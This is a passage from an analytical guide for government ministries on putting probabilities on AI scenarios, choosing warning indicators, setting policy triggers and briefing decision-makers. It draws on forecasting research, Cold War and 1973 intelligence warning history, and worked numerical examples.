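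Tetlock sorted experts into "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea, and "foxes", who draw on many ideas and doubt all of them. Foxes were the better forecasters in general, but they did worst here, with probabilities that added up to 209 per cent on average. Hedgehogs mostly dismissed the unusual possibilities and so avoided the error. They treat history the same way. Tetlock and Lebow (2017), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, found that experts committed to a theory were more likely to reject the idea that a past event nearly went another way. According to LeCompte's summary in *Expert Political Judgment*, the error was also larger among specialists in the subject than among others, and larger for scenarios of change than for scenarios of continuity. A ministry's AI team is therefore especially prone to it, because it is full of open-minded specialists reading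 about upheaval.

Experts can scale their probabilities down to total 100 per cent, but the distortion remains. Suppose an official gives the five UK worlds 40, 40, 30, 25 and 23 per cent, which also total 158. Dividing by 1.58 gives 25, 25, 19, 16 and 15, but a world that gained ten points from a vivid description keeps most of its advantage. Tetlock's foxes did not return to their original forecasts after such an adjustment, and their accuracy fell to that of the hedgehogs.

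Bryan Caplan (Econlib, 2006) concludes that scenario consultants are overconfident in their own method. The totals support him, since probabilities that add up to 158 per cent must be wrong whatever happens. The evidence on accuracy is weaker because it comes from a couple of questions. One was whether Quebec would leave Canada, and voters in the 1995 referendum rejected independence by about one percentage point. An expert who had raised her estimate of a break-up was marked down even though the vote was that close.

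### Multiplying along a path and adding up the routes

An official who has learned to distrust stories may underestimate how likely their endings are. Suppose a sequence has six steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of following from the ones before. The whole sequence then has a 26 per cent chance (0.8⁶), but the ending is more likely than that if other routes could also lead to it.

The hospital monopoly could come about in five ways. The leading company might buy its rival, win a national tender, outlast a bankrupt competitor, win a patent case, or become so common in large hospitals that small ones copy them. If each route has a 10 per cent chance and they are independent, the chance that none of them happens is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. The monopoly therefore has a 41 per cent chance, although anyone who wrote up a single route would correctly report that that route will probably not happen.

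The chance of the monopoly depends on how the routes are connected. If at most one of them can happen, their chances add up to 50 per cent. If all five depend on the same cause, such as hospitals having lost the staff who could buy without software, they will tend to happen together or not at all, and the chance of the monopoly falls towards 10 per cent. An analyst who lists the routes should therefore also ask what causes they share.

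Common causes have the opposite effect along a single path. Suppose there is an even chance that AI research will turn out to be easy to automate. If it does, each of six steps has a 98 per cent chance, and if it does not, each has a 62 per cent chance. Each step alone then has an 80 per cent chance, and multiplying these figures again gives 26 per cent. But the true chance of the whole sequence is 47 per cent, because the steps tend to succeed or fail together. The multiplication is valid only if each figure is the chance of that step given that all the earlier ones have happened. People who estimate the steps one at a time easily forget this condition, and their totals come out too low.

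Kahneman and Tversky expected people to underrate an outcome that could happen in many unlikely ways. A risk that recurs every year is one such outcome, because it could happen in any of those years. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues give the example of a nuclear war with a 1 per cent chance each year. The chance of at least one war in a century is 1 minus 0.99 to the power of 100, or 63.4 per cent. Adding the yearly chances would wrongly give 100 per cent, and averaging them would wrongly give 1 per cent.

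An event sequence tends to leave out a serious AI accident for the same reason that *AI 2027* has few strange events, but a description of 2036 can include one at some unspecified time in the past ten years, which may be quite likely. The end state's probability should then include all the routes to it, and the sequence should be presented with the share of that probability that its own route accounts for.

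### Why the most likely path arrives early

Estimates of dates go wrong in a similar way. A step in an AI sequence, such as building a data centre or passing a law, can finish only a little early but can overrun by years, so its most likely duration is usually shorter than its average. Suppose a step has a 40 per cent chance of taking 3 months, a 30 per cent chance of taking 5 and a 30 per cent chance of taking 11. Its most likely duration is 3 months, its median is 5 and its average is 6.

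If an author writes five such steps in a row and chooses the most likely duration for each, the story lasts 15 months. The expected length is 30 months, the sum of the steps' average durations. Most likely durations can't be added in this way. In this example, 15 months is also the shortest possible length, and it requires all five steps to be quick. If the steps are independent, the chance of that is 1 per cent, and the median length is 29 months.

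The steps may not be independent. If one cause, such as the supply of computing power, sets the pace of every step, they will all be quick or all be slow. The sequence then has a 40 per cent chance of taking 15 months, a 30 per cent chance of taking 25 months and a 30 per cent chance of taking 55 months. Fifteen months is now the most likely length, although the median is 25 and the average is still 30. So whether a fast story is fair depends on what links its steps, which readers cannot guess, though the author may know. Confusion between modal and median dates also fed the argument over the year in the title of *AI 2027*.

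Which outcome is "most likely" also depends on how the author divides up the possibilities. Suppose three companies each have a 20 per cent chance of becoming the hospitals' only supplier, and there is a 40 per cent chance that several suppliers survive. An author who follows the most likely single outcome will write a story with several suppliers, even though the chance of a monopoly is 60 per cent. It is safer to choose between monopoly and competition first, and then choose a company.

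The most useful figure for the minister is usually the chance that an event will happen before she is ready for it, rather than its modal or median date. Suppose the five steps lead to mass layoffs and the ministry needs 24 months to build its payment system. If the steps are independent, there is a 20 per cent chance that the layoffs arrive before the system is ready. She can compare that risk with the cost of starting early. If the briefing gives only "15 months", she may give up on the system, and if it gives only "29 months", she may think she has five months to spare.

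### Training people to forecast

Most officials who read such figures need practice in using them. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), Jeffrey Friedman (not the Friedman who criticised *Plan A*) analysed more than 60,000 judgments by national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. The officials were overwhelmingly overconfident and especially prone to false positives, accepting too many statements that were not true. He found the same biases in the general public and thought that training could reduce them.

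The best comparison between thinking in scenarios and in probabilities comes from the Good Judgment Project, a team in a forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence research agency. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes how the team randomly assigned about 1,600 volunteers to scenario training, probability training or no training in the tournament's first year. Each course took about 45 minutes.

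Scenario training taught people to imagine new futures, consider more possibilities and use decision trees. It also warned them against predicting too much change and giving mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100 per cent. Probability training taught people to start from base rates (how often similar events had happened before), average the estimates of models, polls and experts, and extend trends. It warned them against overconfidence and ignoring base rates.

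The volunteers then answered forecasting questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between a forecast and what happened, so lower scores are better. On a yes-or-no question, a forecast of 50 per cent always scores 0.5, while a forecast of 90 per cent scores 0.02 if the event happens and 1.62 if it does not. The table gives average first-year scores for questions that stayed open for at least a month.

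| Training | Working alone, first week | Working alone, last week | In teams, first week | In teams, last week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Scenario | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Probability | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.19 |

Over the whole year, people with probability training were the most accurate, followed by those with scenario training and then those with no training. Both differences were modest but statistically significant. In the last week, however, teams with scenario training did slightly worse than untrained teams. The researchers kept only probability training for the second year, when people who received it were again more accurate than those with no training. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) followed such training through four years of tournaments and found that less than an hour of it improved accuracy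 by 6 to 11 per cent.

Scenario training helped even though Tetlock's scenario exercises had confused his experts. One likely reason is that the course explicitly warned people about the errors those experts made. Mellers and colleagues did not test the warnings separately from imagining scenarios, so this is a guess, but a briefer loses nothing by giving the warnings.

The experiment is a limited guide to AI briefings because its questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and few AI decisions concern the next three months. The volunteers also learned to invent their own futures, whereas a minister reads someone else's. Still, the result is clear enough to support teaching base rates and averaging first to the analysts who will put probabilities on a ministry's scenarios.

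### Refusing to give likelihoods, and asking for them

The Government Office for Science gives no likelihoods for its five worlds of 2030. This is normal for scenario planning, which CNAS (2017), a Washington security think tank, describes as meant to inspire creative thinking without assessing likelihood. Leaving likelihoods out also has a practical advantage, because an official who reads that Take-Off, one of the five worlds, has a 5 per cent chance may stop reading about it.

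There is also a technical reason. An end state combines facts, just as a sequence combines events. Slow Burn specifies outcomes for six uncertainties. If each outcome had an even chance and they were independent, the chance of all six would be under 2 per cent. Almost any world described in such detail would be similarly unlikely, so honest probabilities for the five worlds would all be close to zero, and most of the probability would lie outside them.

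Surveys can avoid this by asking which description will come closest to the truth. The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock works, did so in 2025 with a panel of AI experts. They read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030, then estimated what share of the panel would choose each one as closest to the truth at the end of 2030. On average, they gave rapid progress a little under a quarter, slow progress slightly more than a quarter, and moderate progress the rest. The question ensures that the shares add up to 100 per cent and that the forecasts can be scored once the panel has chosen.

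These figures are more useful than none, but they are easy to misread. The rapid description got nearly a quarter because it stands for every future that is closer to it than to the other two. If the institute had written two versions of the moderate description, they would have split its share. The problem is worse in the UK set, which has no scenario with very fast progress and AI that people can control. Such a future would have to count as Take-Off, which it resembles in speed, or as Augmented Growth, which it resembles in safety.

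An average can also hide disagreement. If a quarter of a panel is certain that progress will be rapid and the rest are certain that it will not be, the average is 25 per cent, the same as if everyone had said 25. The minister should see the spread of estimates. She should also see the date of the survey, because estimates made in 2025 don't account for anything AI systems have done since.

Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) treat forecasting unique political events as a skill that people can improve. Some people object that nobody can give a probability to something that will happen only once, but they note that others consider every event unique in some way. The evidence that people can forecast events many years ahead is weaker. Tetlock and colleagues checked forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead, and found that specialists beat generalists at predicting which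 countries would get nuclear weapons but not at predicting changes to borders. They describe their samples as small and their probability scale as flawed. Nuclear programmes also take decades and leave traces, which makes them easier to follow than AI, which has repeatedly advanced faster than forecasters expected.

The UK team's refusal therefore makes sense for the narratives, but it leaves the labour ministry without the figure it needs. The ministry's choice between adoption grants and a training service depended on whether Transformation Economy and Take-Off together had more or less than a one-in-three chance. Officials can estimate the chance of large, AI-driven layoffs by 2030 before they read any of the worlds, so that the vivid descriptions don't influence the estimate. Then they can list the routes to such layoffs, estimate the chance of each and combine the estimates. The total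 will often be higher than their first estimate, either because the list reminded them of routes they had missed or because unpacking inflated the total, and they should work out which before settling on a range.

The ministry's briefing might then read: "In November 2026 our analysts put the chance of large AI layoffs by 2030, by any route, at 20 to 40 per cent. Transformation Economy shows one way this could happen, and we expect events to differ from it." Because the range includes one third, the ministry cannot use it to choose between the original grants and the training service. If the ministry adds the unemployment trigger, however, the grants have the higher average score until the chance of the two worst worlds reaches about 64 per cent. That is far above the analysts' range, so the range is enough to choose the grants with the trigger over the training service.

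## Choosing indicators and reading them

In November 2026, the labour ministry's analysts put the chance of large AI layoffs at 20 to 40 per cent. That range will soon be out of date. To revise it, they must decide what to watch and how much each observation should change their estimate. Military intelligence officers have worked on this problem for decades, because a government that waits for proof of an attack usually gets the proof too late.

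### How warning analysts work

Cynthia Grabo's *Warning Intelligence* (1987) describes the method she used for thirty years as a warning analyst for the US Department of Defense. American agencies began to develop it in the late 1940s, when the Soviet blockade of Berlin made them fear a sudden war. They listed steps a country might take before attacking, such as calling up reservists or moving ammunition forward. They called each step an indicator and a sighting of it an indication.

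An analyst can draw up such a list from logic (no army fights without ammunition), from the adversary's military doctrine, and from what it did in its last war. She then collects reports on every item and arranges them by the date of the events, because reports arrive out of order. Suppose someone watching an AI company learns in May that it rented a guarded building in February. In June he learns that it stopped publishing one line of research in January, and in July that the head of that research moved to the new building in March. Arranged by date, the reports suggest that the company decided in January to start something secret, which is easy to miss in the order they arrived.

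Next the analyst judges the pattern as a whole. Military and political specialists can normally ignore each other's work, but Grabo wanted them to combine their reports in a crisis, because the same troop movement means different things depending on what the country's leaders are trying to achieve. She thought faulty analysis had caused more warning failures than missing information had. In almost every failure, she wrote, somebody had been right and had not been given a proper hearing.

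The analyst also has to distinguish preparation from intention. A government may mobilise to attack, to frighten a neighbour into concessions, or to defend itself. Grabo looks at scale and urgency. Threats and propaganda take little effort, but a sudden, disruptive build-up well beyond the needs of defence makes an attack likely, because governments seldom undertake one with no thought of using it.

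Timing is harder to judge. The most visible preparations often finish early, so an attack may follow a quiet period. Some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968 had been waiting at the border since May. Hitler repeatedly postponed his attack on Western Europe. The Dutch had heard about many of the earlier dates from a source in Berlin, and they did not put their forces on alert for the actual attack in May 1940.

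The method suits a government that suspects a rival of secretly building a forbidden AI system, because the problem is almost the same as Grabo's, with chips and electricity in place of ammunition. It suits mass layoffs less well, because thousands of employers would cause them without any common plan, so the ministry has no intention to discover. Analysts of AI also lack the best source for a list of indicators, which is what the adversary did last time. Nobody has yet seen AI take over its own research or replace a country's office workers, so their lists rest mostly on logic.

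### How much a sign should change a belief

An indicator is useful if it appears much more often in one future than in the others. In an invented example, an analyst gives a 20 per cent chance to a "fast path", in which AI systems do most AI research by the end of 2028. She is considering two indicators. She expects the first, record spending on data centres in 2027, in 80 per cent of fast-path futures and 60 per cent of the others. She expects the second, an announcement by a leading company that AI agents now choose and run most of its experiments, in 60 per cent of fast-path futures and 10 per cent of the others.

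Counting worlds makes the calculation easy. Of 100 possible worlds, 20 are fast and 80 are not. Record spending appears in 16 of the fast worlds and 48 of the others, so if she sees it, the chance that she is in a fast world is 16 out of 64, or 25 per cent. The announcement appears in 12 fast worlds and 8 others, so if she sees it, her belief that the world is fast rises to 12 out of 20, or 60 per cent.

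| Sign | Fast worlds | Other worlds | Belief if it appears | Belief if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record spending on data centres | 80% | 60% | 25% | 11% |
| AI agents run most experiments | 60% | 10% | 60% | 10% |

The last column shows that the absence of a common sign can be informative. Record spending hardly strengthens the case for a fast path, but if spending fell, the analyst should roughly halve her belief in it. Newspapers will report record spending but may not mention an ordinary year.

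A report of a sign is weaker evidence than the sign itself. Suppose the company keeps its methods secret, so the analyst hears a report of the change only half the time when it has happened, and hears a false report 5 per cent of the time when it has not. Hearing a report should then raise her belief from 20 to 46 per cent, rather than to the 60 per cent that seeing the change directly would justify.

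Several weak signs can add up if they are independent. Five signs like the data-centre record would together raise a probability of 20 per cent to just over 50 per cent. Material for insurance analysts from the Casualty Actuarial Society (2019) suggests using several mildly diagnostic indicators in this way. But if all five signs come from one cause, such as a fall in the price of chips, the last four add almost nothing. Grabo similarly warns that two reports can seem to confirm each other when both came from the same original source.

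It is hard to judge how often a sign would appear in each future. Ramsey and Boerner tried to do this for the American government's warning centre in the early 1960s, in *A Study in Indications Methodology*. They took 28 of the centre's 123 indicators of war and asked five experienced people to weigh each one against seven explanations, ranging from a planned surprise attack to a diplomatic crisis with no military intent. A weight of +2 meant that the sign strongly supported the explanation, and −2 meant that it counted strongly against it.

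The judges agreed closely on many indicators but hardly at all on others. When they wrote down their reasons, some turned out to have understood the explanations differently. Ramsey and Boerner therefore broke each explanation down into seven features, including the attacker, the target and the weapons. People who disagree about whether an indicator points to "rapid AI progress" may likewise have different kinds of progress in mind, and should agree on which kind they mean before discussing the indicator.

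They then averaged the judges' weights for eight of the indicators. Limited war and guerrilla war had almost the same pattern of weights, so an analyst with only those eight indicators could not have told them apart. General war stood out through signs such as a wider submarine barrier and, less obviously, a sudden softening of propaganda, which might be meant to lull the enemy. The weights are rougher than probabilities, and five experts who agree can all be wrong. Comparing weights across futures is still a good test of any list of indicators, since an indicator with the same weight for two futures cannot help distinguish them.

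The CIA analyst Richards Heuer made that comparison the centre of a method called analysis of competing hypotheses, which he describes in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). Analysts write the possible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then ask which explanations each piece of evidence helps to separate. In his example, a high temperature shows a doctor that a patient is ill but is little help in deciding which illness it is. Heuer also advises analysts to look for evidence against each explanation, because they can always find more support for a theory they favour.

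### A list that found what its authors feared

In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, told a closed meeting of his officers that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack, and he ordered a worldwide search for signs of it. The operation was called RYaN, from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. Fischer (1997) points out in *A Cold War Conundrum*, a CIA history, that the KGB's own assessment that year was a long-range forecast that the Soviet Union was losing ground, and that it described no imminent attack.

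The KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984) lists signs that officers had to watch for, including unusual numbers of official cars parked at the White House, people working late in government offices, former presidents arriving in Washington and officials suddenly leaving dinners and balls. According to the blog Strategic Study India (2014), the full catalogue had 292 indicators, and hundreds of KGB officers worked on the programme.

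Cars at the White House would be a sign of any crisis, since American officials also worked late over Lebanon, a budget or a scandal. The list had better entries, such as crews loading nuclear weapons onto aircraft not normally on alert. But an officer in Washington could count cars far more easily than he could see into a bomber base, so the weakest indicators were the easiest to report.

The catalogue also made innocent explanations hard to accept. One entry listed troops who stayed at high readiness "under the pretext to conduct exercises", so an exercise, normally a reason to relax, counted as a sign of attack.

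Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who secretly worked for Britain, later described a vicious circle in which stations abroad had to report alarming information even when their own officers did not believe it. The reports alarmed Moscow, which then asked for more. If Andropov was already certain of the attack, no evidence could have made him less certain, because someone who starts at 100 per cent gives no probability to any alternative.

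American warning analysts ran a similar risk. *Monitoring of War Indicators*, an article in the CIA's journal, describes their work as cultivating a "mental attitude" that leads them to assess every Soviet action first as possible preparation for war. Grabo rejected the idea that warning analysts should assume the worst case, because analysts who did so would soon lose all credibility. Andropov's staff did not face that problem, because the alarm had come from the leadership.

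A ministry could repeat RYaN's mistake by asking its AI team for "signs of an AI takeover" and praising whoever finds the most. A safer approach would be to ask for signs that distinguish a takeover from ordinary software failures, and to have one analyst argue each month that nothing unusual is happening.

### Signs that people explained away

Israel made the opposite mistake in 1973. Its military intelligence believed Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep into Israel, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. By early October both armies had massed at the front. Analysts explained the Egyptian build-up as an exercise and the Syrian one as fear of an Israeli attack. When Soviet advisers' families left in a hurry on 4 and 5 October, military intelligence still officially rated war unlikely. Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October, Yom Kippur.

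American analysts were wrong too. Batchelder's *Combating Surprise* quotes a later official review that called their conclusions "quite simply, obviously, and starkly—wrong". Less than a year before the war, Grabo's *A Handbook of Warning Intelligence* (1972) had already set out the method for them, although the government had printed only a few copies.

Each explanation was reasonable on its own, but the mistake was to explain the signs away one at a time. An analyst who gives war a 1 per cent chance and sees a sign that is six times as likely before a war should move to about 6 per cent, which still feels like "no". If she sees three such independent signs, she should reach 69 per cent. But if she finds an innocent explanation for each one and returns to 1 per cent before looking at the next, her estimate will never pass about 6 per cent.

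The Israelis also failed to consider that Egypt might attack without expecting to win. They were largely right that Egypt could not defeat them, but President Sadat expected political gains even from an attack that failed militarily, so the military balance did not deter him. An analyst who asks only whether the other side can win will interpret every sign with the wrong question in mind. Asking only whether an AI system could really replace a company's accountants has the same weakness, because the company may dismiss them on the basis of a sales presentation.

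Earlier false alarms had made the real warning in 1973 harder to believe. Israel had carried out a costly mobilisation that spring after similar warnings, and no attack came. Hours before the war, a well-placed source told Israel that it would start that day. The army had time to begin calling up reserves, but too little to get them to the front. Ikani (2025) argues in *Beyond the Binary* that warnings fall on a spectrum from full success to complete failure. The last-minute warning of 1973 falls between the two, and a ministry that reviews its own AI warnings will probably find that most of them do too.

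### Do structured techniques help?

After failures like these, intelligence agencies taught their analysts "structured analytic techniques", which make people write out their reasoning in steps. Heuer's table is the best known. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, RAND, 2016) reported that American agencies had made little systematic effort to find out whether the techniques worked. In a small sample of intelligence papers, those that used the techniques considered a wider range of outcomes.

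Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) ran a stricter test in *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy*. They trained one group of working analysts in Heuer's method and let a comparable group work as it liked. Both groups judged which of four invented tribes a person belonged to, so the researchers could calculate the right answer. The trained analysts were better at judging which information was useful, but the untrained analysts gave slightly more accurate probabilities.

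The researchers then improved the answers using only arithmetic, by adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 per cent and averaging them across analysts. This cut the average error by 61 per cent. *Restructuring Structured Analytic Techniques in Intelligence* (2018), by Tetlock and three co-authors, also criticises the techniques because they are designed to counter one bias without allowing for the risk that they may push people too far the other way.

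The experiment used an invented problem with a known answer, which left out much of what Heuer worried about, such as a group's loyalty to its theory. It therefore could not show whether the method would have helped the Israelis in 1973. Still, the result suggests a sensible way to divide the work. Analysts can use a table of futures and signs to choose indicators, since judging usefulness is what the training improved. Each analyst would then estimate the probabilities alone, and someone would average the estimates.

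### Early warning signs for AI

*Artificial Canaries* (Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone, 2021) proposes a way to choose indicators for AI. The title refers to the birds that warned coal miners of bad air. Experts name the milestones they think AI must pass on the way to some important change, such as AI that can do most human work. They then draw an arrow from each milestone to every other one it makes easier. A milestone with many outgoing arrows is a good canary, because reaching it would open the way to many others at about the same time.

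The two abilities that stood out in their map for very general AI were a flexible memory, which lets a system store what it learns and use it later in a different setting, and the ability to form abstract concepts and manipulate them like symbols. Both are more informative indicators than another rise in computing power, because experts expect that rise on almost every path.

The map can also be wrong. If AI systems reach the end by a route that the experts did not draw, people see no canary milestone reached beforehand and are falsely reassured. The method gives no dates or probabilities either, so an official who learns that AI has reached a canary milestone knows that more is coming but needs another source to estimate how soon.

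The Forecasting Research Institute has tested a method that does use probabilities. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), its researchers interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction. They asked each which events in the next few years would most change their view of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They then asked what would matter most if that event happened, and what would matter most if it did not, to build a tree. The interviews produced 75 questions.

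The researchers measured each question by how much its answer was likely to move a forecaster's belief. In the earlier example, record spending has a 64 per cent chance of appearing. It would raise the analyst's estimate by 5 points, and its absence would lower it by 9, for an average shift of about 6 points. The announcement about AI agents has only a 20 per cent chance of appearing, but it would raise her estimate by 40 points, and its absence would lower it by 10. Its average shift is 16 points, so the announcement is the better one to ask about, even though the answer will probably be no.

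Eight superforecasters judged the questions from the trees with answers due by 2030 to be, on average, nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. This large difference reflects what eight people expect to learn, and nobody can check before 2100 whether they should have learned it.

Another of the institute's studies, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), brought together people who put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 20 per cent and people who put it at 0.12 per cent. After weeks of discussion, one of the best questions they could find with an answer by 2030 was expected to narrow the gap by about one percentage point. A few years of watching indicators is therefore unlikely to settle a disagreement among a ministry's experts about the end of the century. Indicators are much easier to use for layoffs by 2030, because the event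 is close and many of the steps leading to it would be visible.

### Measures that wear out

An indicator can have a high diagnostic value one year and none two years later. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming problems, each with tests that check whether an AI system has solved it. When OpenAI released it in 2024, a high score was good evidence of progress towards AI that could do a programmer's work. In February 2026 OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value (Epoch AI, *SWE-bench Verified*, 2026). Some of the problems had appeared in models' training data, and many of the tests OpenAI checked rejected correct solutions.

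A model that has seen the answers scores too high, and tests that reject good solutions make a model score too low. An official who sees only the score cannot know which fault affected it more. Two models could also differ by a few points because one remembers more answers or happens to write solutions in the style the tests accept.

A test also stops being useful as an indicator when models become too good at it. Suppose analysts had agreed in 2024 that a score of 60 per cent would point to a fast path. Once every leading model passes 60 per cent, such a score is consistent with every future still possible, so seeing another one doesn't help analysts tell those futures apart. Companies can speed this up by training for a test they know governments watch.

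Even a perfect programming test would now be a poor guide to which of the UK's 2030 scenarios is unfolding, because AI writes nearly all code even in Slow Burn. The ministry should track how firms use AI and whether people lose their jobs, using payroll records, firms' spending on AI and the number of entry-level vacancies. These measures are less exciting than test scores, but AI companies cannot train a model to improve them.

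Indicators can become less informative over time, so the ministry can review each one yearly and reassess how often it would appear in each scenario. When it replaces a measure, it should run the old and new ones together for a while. Otherwise, officials cannot tell whether a shift in the figures came from a real change in conditions or from the switch in measures.

### Turning end states into questions with answers

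J. Peter Scoblic and Tetlock (2020), in *A Better Crystal Ball*, suggest forecasting worlds as detailed as Transformation Economy by breaking each scenario into a cluster of smaller questions that have clear answers within a year or two. Forecasts of these smaller events then show which scenario is becoming more likely. The method combines scenario planners' skill at imagining futures with forecasters' skill at putting probabilities on definite events.

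*Wisdom of the Crowd as Arbiter of Expert Disagreement* (2021), a report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, describes how experts disagreed about where the relationship between the US Defense Department and Silicon Valley was heading. The researchers broke the question down into measurable indicators and asked members of a public forecasting site to predict each one. The forecasts could then show which expert's view was closer to the likely course of events. The experts still had to decide which indicators mattered, and a crowd cannot correct that choice.

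The labour ministry could write two yes-or-no questions about the UK worlds, both with answers due at the end of 2027. The ministry's analysts would then estimate the chance that the answer to each question will be yes in each world. The figures here are invented.

| Question | Slow Burn | Open Frontier | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy | Take-Off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do more than 40% of firms use AI? | 20% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 70% |
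| Have large employers blamed AI for 100,000 redundancies within a year? | 5% | 15% | 10% | 40% | 50% |

The ministry had given the two worst scenarios, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, a combined probability of 20 per cent. A yes to the question about firms would raise that to 28 per cent. A yes to the question about redundancies would raise it to 54 per cent, and a no would lower it to 13 per cent. The redundancy question is therefore the better indicator, but it needs careful wording because employers may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

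The question is useful even before 2028. The ministry's weights and the second row of the table imply a 17 per cent chance of a yes. Suppose good forecasters who know nothing about the five worlds say 25 per cent. To match them, the ministry would have to raise the combined weight of the two worst worlds to about 43 per cent or change the figures in the row. The ministry can discuss this disagreement a year before the answer is known. Questions with dates also let people check the forecasts afterwards, as the AI Futures Project did when it graded the early predictions in *AI 2027*.

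A question can be informative without changing a decision. With the unemployment trigger added, the adoption grants scored higher on average than the training service. If the answer about redundancies is yes, the grants score about 6.3 and the training service about 6.1, so the ministry would still choose the grants. The same answer matters much more to the decision about when to start building the system that pays people who lose their jobs. Before adding an indicator to its list, the ministry should name the decision that some reading of it would change.

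### Triggers and the time a response needs

Research from National Intelligence University (2024) defines warning as communication that prompts and enables a response. By that definition, even an excellent forecast is not a warning if it arrives too late to act on. Triggers save some of the time that governments would otherwise lose arguing about the evidence.

Assumption-based planning is one way to find where a plan needs triggers. James Dewar and colleagues at RAND developed it for the US Army and published it in 1993. Planners list the assumptions behind a plan and pick out those that could fail during its lifetime and would ruin it if they did. For each of these, they choose signposts that would show the assumption was failing. Then they look for actions that would help keep it true and actions that would prepare for its failure.

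The adoption grants are based on the assumption that small firms will use AI to help their staff, not replace them. A signpost might be a survey showing that firms with grants cut jobs faster than similar firms without them. The ministry could help keep the assumption true by paying the grant only after a firm has trained its staff. It could prepare for the assumption failing by building a way to identify people who have lost their jobs to AI, which both of its backcasts required.

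Adaptive pathways are a related method from water management. In *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways*, Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013) ask under what conditions each policy would stop working and which others could then replace it. The result looks like a railway map, with stations where planners can switch policies. London plans its flood defences in this way. The Thames estuary plan, updated in 2023, calls for a decision by 2040 on what should follow the present Thames Barrier, so that the new defences can be ready by 2070. If the sea rises faster than expected, planners would move these dates earlier.

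The thirty years between those dates are the lead time, and a trigger has to allow for it. The ministry's payment system takes 24 months to build. Suppose people will need the payments when unemployment reaches 7 per cent, and unemployment rises by 0.1 of a percentage point a month in a bad year. The ministry would then have to start building when unemployment is 4.6 per cent. Many countries have that rate in ordinary years, so this trigger would constantly give false alarms.

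Other indicators would give a little more notice. British employers must notify the government before they carry out plans to make 20 or more people redundant at one workplace within 90 days, but this gives at most a few weeks' notice. The Casualty Actuarial Society scale ranks indicators by lead time as well as diagnostic value, and a well-planned response on that scale requires more than six months' notice.

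The ministry may do better to shorten the response. If it spends 2027 writing the rules, passing the law and finding out how to identify the people affected, the remaining work might take eight months. The trigger could then rise from 4.6 to 6.2 per cent, a level that would be a real sign of trouble in a country with normally low unemployment. If unemployment rose twice as fast, the trigger would have to drop to 5.4 per cent. The analysts should therefore use the rate of increase from the fastest scenario they want to be ready for.

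A trigger can also be a probability. Grabo thought that if American commanders had heard in early December 1941 that there was even a 10 per cent chance of an attack on Pearl Harbor, they would probably have dispersed the fleet. Losing ships is far worse than moving them unnecessarily. The ministry can make a similar rough calculation. If the payment system costs £100 million and would prevent £500 million of harm if the layoffs came, it is worth building once the chance of layoffs passes 20 per cent. The analysts' range starts at 20 per cent, so on these figures the ministry has no reason to wait for an indicator.

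A trigger can fire when it shouldn't or fail to fire in time. One month's unemployment figure may jump because of a survey error, and a rule that requires three high months in a row avoids that false alarm but delays the trigger by two months. As with the halt order, someone must also have the authority to act when the figure arrives. After a false alarm, people will want to raise the threshold or ignore it, as the Israelis were tempted to do after their mobilisation in the spring of 1973.

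Splitting the response into steps makes a false alarm cheaper. The ministry might hire and train staff to run the payments when unemployment reaches 6.2 per cent, and start the payments at 7 per cent. If unemployment falls back to 5 per cent before reaching 7 per cent, the ministry has paid some people for eight months of training and can move them to its job centres.

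## Briefing a decision-maker and correcting the account as events arrive

The labour ministry now has a likelihood, a list of indicators and a trigger, but these are useful only once the minister knows about them and remembers what they mean. Grabo similarly thought that a warning has to reach a policymaker who can act on it. The minister will also need corrections, because an account of AI can go out of date within months.

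### What officials do with scenario studies

Much of the evidence on how officials use accounts of the future comes from the Netherlands, where ministries and planning agencies have worked with scenarios for decades. *Using scenarios for environmental, nature and spatial planning policy* (Dammers, van ’t Klooster and de Wit, 2019) summarises the surveys for PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency. In a 2008 survey of staff at government departments and related research institutes, nearly everyone knew about scenarios and more than 90 per cent used them. Almost 30 per cent used the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts revises its estimates over several rounds.

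Policymakers who used scenarios seldom used the whole set. Researchers studied how the housing and planning ministry used a set published in 2006. The ministry considered all the scenarios in only a few policy processes and based important decisions, such as its agreements on urban growth, on a single scenario or forecast. The long-term plan for the Randstad, the urban region around Amsterdam and Rotterdam, used two scenarios, both with high economic growth. When the economic crisis hit in 2008, it was unclear which planned investments would still be worthwhile if growth stayed low.

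Analysts weighing the costs and benefits of wider motorways usually presented one scenario, even when they had calculated several. They tended to pick the one with the most traffic growth and call it a forecast or the middle of the range, much as people came to call RCP8.5, a high-emissions climate scenario, "business as usual". Officials also copied figures from the scenarios into investment plans without noticing that the scenarios assumed no change in current policy.

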